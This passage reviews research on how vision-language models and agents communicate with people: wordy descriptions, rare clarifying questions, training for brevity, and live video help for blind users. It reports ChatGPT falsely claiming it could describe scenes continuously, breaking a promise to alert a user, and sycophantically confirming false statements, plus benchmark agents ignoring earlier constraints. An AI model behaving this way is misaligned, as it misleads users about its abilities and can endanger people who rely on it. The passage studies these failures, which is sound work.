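Automatic scoring may reinforce the caption style. On CLIPScore, which rates how well a text matches a picture, GPT-4o's default descriptions scored 80.8 and people's spoken descriptions scored 71.6. A developer who used this score to choose between models would favor the descriptions that listeners understood less often.

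However, the models may also have missed the details that distinguish two similar objects, which takes sharper vision than naming one. Imitating captions explains the vagueness of the descriptions better than their length. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* reports that Gemma 3, before any instruction training, wrote very long descriptions of photos unless it was given examples. When the examples were ordinary captions of four photos, its descriptions became reasonably short, so imitating such captions would make a model briefer.

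### Preference training and missing questions

A rater who compares two responses to the same request is likely to prefer a full answer over a clarifying question, because the benefit of asking appears only after the partner replies. A model trained on these preferences could learn to guess what people mean instead of checking.

The main early evidence comes from text models. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons and appeals for donations. At each of the expert's turns, GPT-3.5 read the real conversation so far and wrote its own reply. GPT-4 then sorted the human and model replies into clarifying questions, follow-up questions, simple acknowledgements and everything else.

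In one lesson, a student said that she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked whether she meant a head girl. GPT-3.5 congratulated her and remarked on the responsibility. GPT-3.5 used the three kinds of act 77.5% less often than people did, on average.

To find out where in training the problem arises, Shaikh and colleagues compared several models on the emotional support conversations. The table shows the percentage of replies of each kind:

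| | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5, instruct version | 29.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, chat version | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral, instruction training only | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral, with preference training | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, chat version with a corrective prompt | 42.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces grounding, but the results for the two Mistral models support this only in part. The model with preference training asked fewer follow-up questions, but it acknowledged more often and asked slightly more clarifying questions, so it used more grounding acts overall. It was less likely than the other model to use each of the three acts where people did, but these differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

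The corrective prompt made GPT-3.5 ask far more follow-up questions than people do. Similarly, newer VLMs asked too rarely in the puzzle games of Poelitz and colleagues and too often in the basket game, where the prompt encouraged questions. Changing how often a model asks is evidently easier than making it ask at the right moment.

Preference training may also make models wordy. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* cites Singhal and colleagues (2024) and Dubois and colleagues (2024) for the finding that training on human preferences lengthens answers. Ma and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They noticed that MiniCPM-V, which learned from another model's feedback, listed every available detail, and they suggest that such feedback doesn't capture the subtleties of how people refer to things. But XComposer, which had only instruction training, used just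 as many unnecessary words under the default prompt and more under the brief one.

Jones and colleagues point out that preference training could teach a model to adapt to its partner if raters like concise and relevant replies. The effect depends on which answers the raters compare and how much of the conversation they see.

### Words that cost nothing

Speaking and listening take people time and effort. Jones and colleagues argue that models have no such reason to be concise. A long description also doesn't strain a model's memory as it would a person's, because the model has access to every earlier word in the conversation. In the formula for efficient description, a model's penalty per word would be zero.

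Caution could also make descriptions long, since a speaker who is unsure what a partner knows should say more, but it can't explain why pairs of GPT-5 kept their long tangram descriptions even when they were almost always right. Preference training tends to reward length, which is a more serious rival explanation. Because it also predicts long descriptions, telling the two explanations apart requires a model without preference training.

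### Seeing the same figure differently

Jones and colleagues attribute the poor results of mixed pairs to differences in how people and models interpret a figure. Their main evidence is that the "humanlike" prompt made GPT-5 as brief as people, but mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs.

Ma and colleagues compared the features that people and three LLaVA models mention when identifying an object. They drew simple scenes in which one of two objects was smaller, lighter, squarer and further to the left, so any of these features would identify it. The more a feature stood out, the more likely people were to mention it, and they slightly preferred position to size. How noticeable a feature was had much less effect on the models' choices. These models often used one visual attribute more than the others and left out position. A listener who expects a description to name the most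 obvious difference may therefore look in the wrong place.

Models can also misunderstand people when there is little room for different interpretations. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested leading multimodal models on patches and grids of colour, which human pairs find easy to describe to each other. The models still had trouble interpreting colour descriptions whose meaning depends on what else is in view. In such cases, the models may be using context poorly rather than seeing the images differently from people.

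### Rewarding success and brevity

Researchers began to change this behaviour by rewarding models for being understood. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024) gave two partners different views of the same scene, so "on the left" could mean something different to each. Pairs of people succeeded 87.6% of the time, and every model did far worse, both as speaker and as listener. An open VLM became a better speaker after it was trained on whether its listeners picked the right object.

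Rewarding a speaker for success does not encourage shorter descriptions. In 2024, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested capable multimodal models in repeated games with photographs and found that, without heavy prompting, the models kept giving detailed descriptions long after their partner had stopped needing them. As listeners, the same models did about as well as people.

For *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained speakers on both success and length. They let models play thousands of turns with each other and turned every turn into training examples:

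1. The speaker model sees four similar pictures, the game so far and the target, and writes four alternative descriptions.
2. A listener model guesses the target from each description.
3. The shortest description that led to a right guess becomes the preferred one.
4. The program pairs it with every alternative that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
5. One of the four descriptions, chosen at random, becomes part of the game's history, and the next turn begins.

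Suppose the speaker writes "a man in a red jacket flying a kite", "man in red jacket", "red jacket" and "man", and only "man" fails. "Red jacket" then ranks above the two longer descriptions because it is shorter, and above "man" because it works. The speaker is trained on these preference pairs.

This method doesn't require setting a penalty per word. It compares length only among descriptions that work, so a description that fails can never win, however short it is.

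The pairs never compare a description with the one from the previous round, but messages can still get shorter over a game because the listener sees the history. "Red jacket" may be too vague the first time, but after a few successful turns the listener can connect it with the right picture, so short descriptions should win more often later in the game. The speaker can learn from this to use fuller descriptions early and shorter ones later.

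Vaduguru and colleagues then had people play as listeners, 65 with photographs and 60 with tangrams. Each person played one game with the trained speaker and one with a comparison speaker. A game had 20 turns, so each of its four pictures came up five times, and listeners learned the right answer after every choice.

With photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by 16% (15% in the paper's abstract). With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The speaker mostly kept words it had already used and dropped others. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people responded 52% faster with photographs and 35% faster with tangrams. Practice explains part of this, but on the last repetition the same people responded faster to the trained speaker than to the comparison speakers.

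Vaduguru and colleagues also trained speakers on only one part of the reward to find out whether both parts were necessary. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. It repeated whole descriptions instead of shortening them. For a speaker trained on brevity alone, the only listener they tested was GPT-5-mini. The speaker's messages were short, but the listener did little better with photographs than the 25% expected from guessing.

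The speakers started from a version of Gemma 3 with no instruction or preference training. Preference training that rewards long single answers therefore can't explain why the success-only speaker's messages didn't get shorter. This is the best evidence that the lack of a penalty for length is enough to keep a model wordy.

The size of the effect depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini as the listener, a speaker based on another model, Pixtral, shortened its messages by only 13.4%, from about nine words to just under eight. The task was also easier than the basket game because it used only four pictures, the model always spoke, and the person could only click. The results don't show whether the model would have adopted a name that a person suggested.

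The tangram speaker's image encoder needed extra training, which used descriptions written by people. The speaker could have succeeded with people because this training improved the model's vision or because it taught the model to interpret the figures as people do.

### Learning from conversations between people

A model can also learn to be brief from examples. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained two text models, Gemma and Llama, on 2,000 television scripts. A program searched the scripts for things that characters mentioned several times, using shorter and shorter phrases. It then built preference pairs that favored the short phrase from the script for repeated mentions and the original long phrase for first mentions. The first-mention pairs were meant to keep the model from using a short phrase before its partner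 could know what it meant. The models also learned to write a special marker before each repeated mention.

Hua and colleagues tested the trained models on a game that was not in their training. The speaker had to describe one of four everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming it, and each object came up six times. GPT-4o-mini played the listener. Over the game, Gemma's messages became 26% shorter, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's became 14% shorter. Their accuracy also improved, while the original models did not become more efficient. The training had almost no effect on the models' scores on a test of general ability.

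People still did better, finishing with messages of 17.3 characters. This figure leaves out the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their wording, apparently because some had misread the instructions as requiring it. Vaduguru and colleagues also found that some speakers didn't settle on short names, and that listeners took longer to respond to these speakers. The usual human baseline therefore describes people who adapt to their partner, and not everyone in these games does.

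Gemma and Llama became briefer without any explicit penalty for using more words. Hua and colleagues suggest that the models learned the pattern in the data rather than the reasons people have for saving effort. The scripts also show that written text contains examples of partners shortening their names for things. Such examples may be too rare in ordinary training data to have much effect, or later training may outweigh them.

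### Feedback on every word

A right or wrong guess at the end doesn't show a speaker which words helped. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, therefore rewarded a VLM for guiding a listener's eyes. They first trained a listener model on recordings of people's eye movements as they heard descriptions of objects in photos. For each word of a new description, this model predicts where a person would look. One of the rewards for a word is:

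reward = (distance from the object before the word − distance after it) ÷ distance at the start

The listener's gaze might start 200 pixels from the object. If "man" brings it to 120 pixels away and "pink" brings it onto the object, the two words score 0.4 and 0.6. Later words score 0 if the gaze stays there.

Wright and Suhr tried several rewards, each with the gaze model or with an ordinary VLM that only pointed to where it thought the object was. They then tested the speakers with 586 people, who heard the descriptions and clicked on the object:

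| Speaker's reward | Listener model in training | Words | Object found | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| Right object at the end | Ordinary | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 |
| Right object at the end | Gaze | 11.0 | 77.7% | 8.3 |
| Right object at any point | Ordinary | 24.4 | 85.0% | 11.3 |
| Right object at any point | Gaze | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 |
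| Progress with each word | Ordinary | 4.4 | 73.9% | 5.0 |
| Progress with each word | Gaze | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 |
| People's descriptions | – | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction to 4.0 words and a rise in success to 80.0%, but these results come from two different speakers. The speaker that used four words was about as successful as the original model.

Rewarding success alone made descriptions longer with an ordinary listener, as it did in the experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues, but shorter with the gaze model. The gaze model had learned from people listening to short descriptions, so long ones may have confused it. Training without a penalty for length doesn't always lead to longer messages, because shorter ones can work better with some listeners.

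Most of the shortening in the last two speakers came from the reward for each word, since the shortening happened with both listeners. The gaze data mainly affected what the speaker said. The four-word speaker was the only model that relied mostly on position, as people do. It sometimes cut too much, describing a bowl as "Bottom-left" where a person said "bowl on bottom left".

The speakers trained with an ordinary listener on each word's progress did about as well as the gaze-trained ones when the listener was another VLM, but slightly worse with people. The difference is small, but it fits the view that a model can learn wordings that work better for other models than for people. Training with simulated listeners can also reward the wrong descriptions. Ma and colleagues found that a leading listener model's judgments of whether a description singled out the object matched people's for only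 about two-thirds of descriptions.

### What a successful fix can prove

A training method can make a model brief without supplying what was originally missing, just as glasses correct short sight even though a lack of glasses doesn't cause it. A penalty for words, examples from television scripts, feedback on each word and a strict prompt all shortened descriptions. At most one of these can be the single thing whose absence made models wordy.

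Comparing two versions of the same training gives better evidence. The speakers in Vaduguru and colleagues' experiment started from the same model and differed only in the rule for choosing the preferred description. The contrast shows that rewarding success alone was not enough in that setting and that adding a penalty changed the outcome. To show why commercial assistants are wordy, researchers would have to train two from the start, varying only the suspected cause.

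On the present evidence, the five explanations rank as follows, from best to least supported:

1. **Words cost nothing.** A controlled comparison with human listeners supports this, but it explains only why descriptions stay long. It can't account for missed norms or for errors that remain when a model is brief.
2. **Models and people see figures differently.** This is the best explanation for mixed pairs that do badly even with short descriptions. The evidence is indirect, because no experiment has measured how each partner sees a figure and then changed only that.
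3. **Preference training leaves questions unrewarded.** The mechanism is plausible, but the before-and-after comparison of text models gave mixed results, and newer models ask more or less depending on their prompts.
4. **Captions address nobody in particular.** This fits the vague descriptions that Ma and colleagues found, but so does poor vision. Training two VLMs on the same pictures, one with ordinary captions and one with descriptions written to help a partner choose, would separate the two.
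5. **Physical norms are rare in web data.** Models follow many norms once someone reminds them, so missing knowledge can explain only some of their failures. Until someone measures how often particular norms appear in the training data, this remains mostly an assumption.

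## Assistants in use, and what to do before deploying them

In the experiments so far, people played games in which the researchers had chosen the pictures and knew the right answers. People who use an assistant in daily life have their own goals, and a mistake can send them the wrong way down a corridor. Blind and low-vision people depend on a VLM's descriptions more than most users, because they often can't check the descriptions by looking.

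In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) observed eight blind and low-vision people using ChatGPT's live video chat, which OpenAI released in December 2024. The user points a phone's camera at something and talks with the model, which answers aloud.

### Live video assistance for blind people

Six of the participants were blind and two had low vision. Most had already used apps that describe photos or connect the user with a sighted helper. The researchers prepared nine everyday tasks. Four involved objects, such as sorting spray bottles by brand and scent or finding the chocolate bar with the most cocoa. Five involved places, such as finding an umbrella in a room, locating the lift, or working out how to tell a driver where to come. Two researchers accompanied each participant, helped when asked, and stepped in when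 safety required it.

ChatGPT did well when the camera already showed the answer. It correctly told one participant which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. When glare hid a label, it asked another participant to tilt the bar away from the light, confirmed that the view had improved, and read the label aloud. This exchange is grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense, because ChatGPT and the participant made sure the label was readable before going on.

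The most common problem was timing, because ChatGPT spoke only when spoken to. All eight participants tried to get it to describe things continuously, and none succeeded. One asked it to tell him when the main label on a spice bottle was readable as he rotated the bottle. ChatGPT agreed, then stayed silent through a full turn. Another participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before finding it.

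Six participants asked ChatGPT whether it could give live descriptions, and it wrongly answered that it could. One had already guessed that it would describe nothing new unless he asked. ChatGPT told him he didn't need to ask specific questions, but it described the scene once and gave no further descriptions as he moved the camera, so he concluded that it was lying to him.

A model with better social skills could have accurately described what it could do, though it still could not have spoken unprompted, because the app only let it answer. A participant who knew about this limit from the start could have moved the camera in steps and asked a question at each one.

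Every participant also noted that the directions were mostly wrong or unclear. ChatGPT told one woman that there was a staircase behind her when there was none. Her camera was pointing forward, so the model could not have been describing what the camera showed at that moment. The app displayed a warning against using it for live navigation, but the warning vanished quickly and screen readers could not read it.

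ChatGPT often responded as if its users could see. It asked them to check things visually, or suggested they find a sighted person to help. Participants learned to tell it about their impairment, but it never fully adapted. Once someone tells a partner they are blind, that fact should be part of their common ground for the rest of the conversation.

One repair did work, but the user had to notice the problem and work out what to ask for. ChatGPT directed a participant with low vision to some glass doors, and she said she couldn't necessarily see them and asked for another landmark. It then told her to head for the bright light, which she could see, and she reached the entrance while also listening for people coming in.

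Chang and colleagues also report that ChatGPT agreed too readily, which they call sycophancy, and that this sometimes led it to confirm false statements or give potentially harmful guidance. Some of the false confirmations may instead have come from misreading the video, and observation alone can't separate the two causes. Either way, a user who can't see the scene is unlikely to catch the mistake.

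The study shows that these failures happen to real users, but not how often. Eight people each used an early version of one product for one session, and no sighted helper did the same tasks for comparison. Some tasks would have been hard even with a human helper, because people also struggle to describe a changing scene quickly enough.

### What players wanted from an agent

In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) had 27 people play a computer game with an agent based on the language model GLM-4.6. The agent received the game state as text, so it did not use vision.

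The game has four pairs of boxes. One box in each pair shows a colour, and the players have to make the other box match by using flowers, wood or moss on it. One player starts with an axe and the other with a pickaxe. Some materials require one tool or the other, so neither player can finish alone. Participants played between two and five games and then filled in a questionnaire.

Most ratings were in the upper part of the scale. People liked that the agent stuck to the task, stated its plans and took the initiative. They also wanted it to explain its plans better, praise them less and stop working as if it were alone. Some had to give it detailed instructions because it didn't understand the game well enough.

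Shaji and colleagues prompted their agent to make a plan before acting and to let the other characters know when it had something to do, although they present its collaborative behaviour as emerging without explicit training. The study is therefore better evidence that people like to hear an agent's plans than that a model will announce them without being told to.

The participants came from a master's programme in autonomous systems and a research institute, so they were probably more patient with such agents than most people. They also had no human partner to compare the agent with. In the basket game, where other participants had human partners, people rated the model much lower.

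### Testing with people as well as copies

Developers can address many of these problems without retraining a model. Training a model to be brief also helps, but companies that build a product on someone else's model often can't do that. Nobody has tested the measures below together, and some of the evidence for them comes from text-only agents.

The first measure is to test an assistant with people before release. Shaji and colleagues also ran 176 games in which two copies of the same model played each other, partly to choose a model for the games with people:

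| | Games won | Average time | What the researchers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 94 of 96 | 504 s | Recovered from errors and considered what its partner could do |
| MiniMax-M2 | 52 of 54 | 510 s | Tried to finish alone and repeated its partner's work |
| Qwen3-Coder | 13 of 26 | 1,395 s | Tried to share out the work but forgot its tools |

MiniMax-M2 was nearly as fast and successful as GLM-4.6 but showed much less awareness of its partner. Qwen3-Coder asked for clarification most often and lost half its games. A developer who looked only at wins would have rejected Qwen3-Coder, perhaps rightly, but would have had no reason to prefer GLM-4.6 to MiniMax-M2. The remarks about selfish play are anecdotal, and MiniMax-M2 never played with a person, so people might not have minded how it played.

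Self-play is still an easy way to eliminate models that can't do the task at all. The people in later tests should resemble the intended users, because a sighted tester would probably not have noticed anything wrong with ChatGPT's instruction to "look for the glass doors."

Developers can also involve users before there is anything to test. *Touvigation* (2026), a system that helps blind and low-vision people find objects in unfamiliar rooms, began with interviews with eight people who used AI visual assistance in their daily lives. Interviews can cover months of use, which a two-hour session can't, but people may not remember exactly what an assistant told them or know when it was wrong.

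### Letting the person lead

In the basket game, accuracy fell fastest when GPT-5.2 directed a person, which suggests letting the person direct where possible. Swapping roles is not enough, because the model was also a poor matcher and would need to follow the person's directions well.

In *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction*, Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2026) built a robot that fetches tools for a person or holds one aluminium frame steady while the person joins it to another. The person can correct the robot with vague requests, such as to move its grip slightly to the left or to fetch something bigger.

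The robot handles such a request in four steps:

1. A program generates possible grips and discards those the robot can't reach without a collision, leaving about 15 on average. For the other task, the options are tools.
2. A VLM chooses one of the options, based on the camera image, the request and what has happened so far.
3. A second check asks whether the choice is really on the list and fits the request. If the person said "right" and the chosen grip is further left, the VLM has to choose again.
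4. The robot acts, and a VLM compares images from before and after to see whether the action worked.

The system gives up after three rejected choices or three failed actions. In earlier trials, further attempts had mostly produced the same bad options.

The real robot held the frame successfully 66.7% of the time. It chose the right tool every time at first, and 75% of the time after a correction. In simulation, checking before acting made the robot's choices more valid. Checking afterwards helped a fast model recover from failures, but it could also lower the success rate by mistaking a successful action for a failure. That mistake could make a robot start again when the frame is already in place, which would disrupt the person holding the bracket.

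A blind person can lead even when only the assistant can see. Participants in Chang and colleagues' study decided where to go themselves, and used ChatGPT to fill gaps in what they learned from a cane, touch or hearing. In hallways they rarely asked about obstacles, which the cane would find, and asked about signs and lifts instead. One participant said he would never let such a tool replace his own mobility skills.

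This division of work fails when the assistant has the information that decides the next step, such as where the door is, because the assistant then has to direct the person. It could give instructions in short instalments, as human speakers do, and wait for the person to confirm each one, but nobody has yet tested whether this would prevent the mistakes ChatGPT made.

### Stating intentions before acting

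Players in Shaji and colleagues' study liked hearing the agent's plans, and in MECoBench's simulated household tasks, teams did better on tasks where the agents announced their plans. Neither result shows how much an assistant should announce, or when.

Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, divide the decision into three parts:

- What to communicate: the system's current state, the reasons for its behaviour, or what it will do next.
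- The level of the task: an immediate action, a short sequence of steps, or the overall goal.
- How to communicate it: by sight, sound or touch.

For example, a delivery drone might beep as it descends, a robot that is ready to drill in a noisy workshop might make a worker's wristband vibrate, and a car might display two routes with their times so the driver can choose. Li and colleagues recommend explaining more during planning or when the task is unfamiliar, and less during fast work. Urgent warnings should come at once, while long-term plans can wait for a quiet moment.

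The scheme helps find gaps. For example, it shows that ChatGPT's live video chat gave its warning about navigation visually, to people who couldn't see it. But Li and colleagues give no results from users, so the scheme is a list of choices to test, not evidence that any of them works.

Announcing an action can also cause harm. The participant with the spice bottle acted on a promise of something the app could not do, and would have been better off without that promise. Before letting a model announce what it will do, a developer should check which actions the product can carry out, and have the model state the relevant limits.

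### Writing norms into the prompt

A developer can also write the norms into the prompt. In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025), GPT-4 helps a person reach a gem on a grid with locked doors. The person asks GPT-4 for keys or to open doors, and some of the requests are unclear. The researchers gave GPT-4 written descriptions of 25 grids and 55 requests.

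One version of the prompt turned Grice's maxims into tests for the person's request:

| Problem with the request | Maxim | Example | What GPT-4 should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Quantity | Asks for "the red keys" without saying how many | Work out the missing detail and act |
| Invalid | Quality | Asks for a blue key when there is none | Say so and offer alternatives |
| Irrelevant | Relation | Asks whether the agent can dance | Steer back to the task |
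| Ambiguous | Manner | Asks to unlock a red door when there are two identical ones | Ask which one |

GPT-4 had to name any problem before responding. The other prompt left out the norms but kept the rest of the background, including the instructions on common ground. Both prompts contained 14 worked examples.

| | With norms | Without norms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 95.3% | 74.7% |
| Correct options when asking for clarification | 97.7% | 90.7% |
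| Relevance of replies | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Clarity of replies | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Average length of replies, in characters | 228 | 401 |

In one case, two red doors stood between the person and the gem. When asked for "the red keys", GPT-4 brought two if it had been given the norms and only one if it hadn't. The difference was statistically significant for correct actions but not for the clarification options.

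The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Grice's norms. When GPT-4 was given the norms, it also had an extra reasoning step, and its examples were labelled with the same categories that the test used. A prompt telling it to check each request for missing or conflicting details might have worked as well. The replies may be shorter partly because GPT-4 had already written out its reasoning about the request in a separate field. One of the researchers also scored the results, and no one talked to the system live.

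Saad and colleagues nevertheless got a large improvement with a prompt that contained norms, while GPT-5.2 stayed wordy in the basket game with a prompt that also contained them. This is probably because Saad and colleagues' prompt gave instructions for each kind of case. More specific instructions also had more effect in NormAct and in the later basket games.

Specific instructions have to anticipate the situation. Saad and colleagues found the prompt laborious to write and doubt that the approach would scale to broader tasks. When people use an assistant in shops, kitchens and stations, situations will arise that its prompt does not cover.

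### Asking when a reference is ambiguous

The rule in Saad and colleagues' prompt is a sensible starting point for deciding when to ask. The assistant should act if the context makes clear what the person wants, and ask if two things fit the request equally well. In the experiment, GPT-4 identified the type of request correctly in 52 of 55 cases. In the other three, it mistook clear requests for incomplete ones.

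Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. Suppose a question takes 5 seconds to ask and answer, and bringing the wrong tool wastes 60 seconds. If the answer always identifies the right tool, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. If a mistake takes only 10 seconds to undo, asking saves time on average only when that chance is above 50%.

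Kato and colleagues' robot acts on a vague request and lets the person correct it, which is reasonable when the correction takes a few words. Doing the same for a blind person approaching a staircase would be reckless, because a mistake could cause a fall.

A model can apply such a rule only if it has a fair idea of how likely it is to be wrong. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzles, adding easily confused pieces barely changed the models' uncertainty, so a model's reported confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask a question. It may work better to have the model look for other objects that fit the person's words and, if it finds any, ask which one the person means. This also depends on the model being able to tell similar objects apart.

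### Scoring collaboration apart from task success

A model can finish a task while ignoring the person it works for. In *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out 101 computer tasks by typing commands. Each task had two versions. In one, the agent received complete instructions at the start. In the other, a simulated user gave the instructions gradually, changed some of them, and created situations that tested collaboration, such as asking the agent to bundle up sensitive files as if that were routine.

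Tests on the computer's final state determined whether the task had succeeded. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded how the agent had handled each situation. Among successful runs with a user, 91.0% failed at least one applicable collaboration check.

The figure sounds worse than it is, because one failure is enough for a whole run to count as failed. Each task includes six planned situations. If an agent handled each one correctly two-thirds of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right in (2/3)^6, or about 9%, of runs. The result is therefore consistent with agents that collaborate properly most of the time but rarely do so for a whole task.

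The agents followed a series of changing requests in 98.8% of cases, but kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% and handled conflicting instructions properly in 29.3%. They tended to do what the user had asked for last. When an agent violated an earlier constraint, the fault was nearly always in the finished work. Some of these cases also had checks on communication, and in 53.3% of them the agent passed every such check, so it had responded appropriately in conversation but still violated the constraint.

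Collaboration scores also depend on the program that connects a model to the computer. These are some results from the runs with a user, in percent:

| | Claude Code: tasks completed | Claude Code: collaboration | Terminus-2: tasks completed | Terminus-2: collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.4 | 46.9 | 62.4 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.4 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 51.5 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
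| Kimi K3 | 51.5 | 41.4 | 47.5 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 14.7 | 47.5 | 19.1 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed nearly as many tasks with Terminus-2 as with Claude Code, but its collaboration score fell from 53.5% to 14.6%. Developers therefore need to test the finished product, because a model's good score in another program may not carry over.

The scoring probably exaggerates such differences. A type of situation counts towards the score only if the model handles it correctly in at least 75% of the tasks where it occurs, so a model that managed 74% for every type would score zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0% for safety with Terminus-2 means it fell below 75% in every type of safety situation. Liu and colleagues interpret the score as a sign that the model actively ignored safety warnings, but the score alone isn't enough evidence for that.

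Other reasons for caution are that the user was a model following a script, the judge came from the same family as two of the tested models, and no images were involved. But the idea of a separate checklist is easy to apply to visual assistants. Chang and colleagues' observations suggest some items for it, such as whether the assistant admits what it can't see, remembers that the user is blind, and keeps a promise to speak up.

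### The cost of more talk

Agents take longer when they work with a user. In RealCLI, they typically made between 1.4 and 3.6 times as many tool calls, depending on the model. In Claude Code, the overall success rate was about the same with a user (46.8%) as without one (47.4%). Involving the user turned 17.9% of runs from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure. These figures don't isolate the value of asking questions, because agents in the version with a user also started with less information.

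An assistant's speech can also interfere with navigation. Several blind participants in Chang and colleagues' study found their way partly by listening to footsteps and voices, and an assistant that described everything would compete with those sounds. Vibrations would leave their hearing free but can convey much less information. Participants wanted selective descriptions. One suggested that if the assistant knew he was looking for stairs, it should tell him when it detected a sign for them.

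Some people want a tool rather than a partner. The participants in Chang and colleagues' study treated ChatGPT as an aid to their own skills. They liked its cheerful, natural voice, but the voice led them to expect human abilities, and they lost trust when ChatGPT gave confusing answers. In Shaji and colleagues' study, some players suggested presenting the agent as a pet so that people would expect less of it. Others wanted it to be more human, for instance by understanding sarcasm.

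Developers could offer a choice between a quiet mode and a talkative one, and remove praise from both. An assistant in quiet mode would still need to follow some norms. The man with the spice bottle wanted something close to an alarm, and the assistant failed him because it said it would alert him and didn't.
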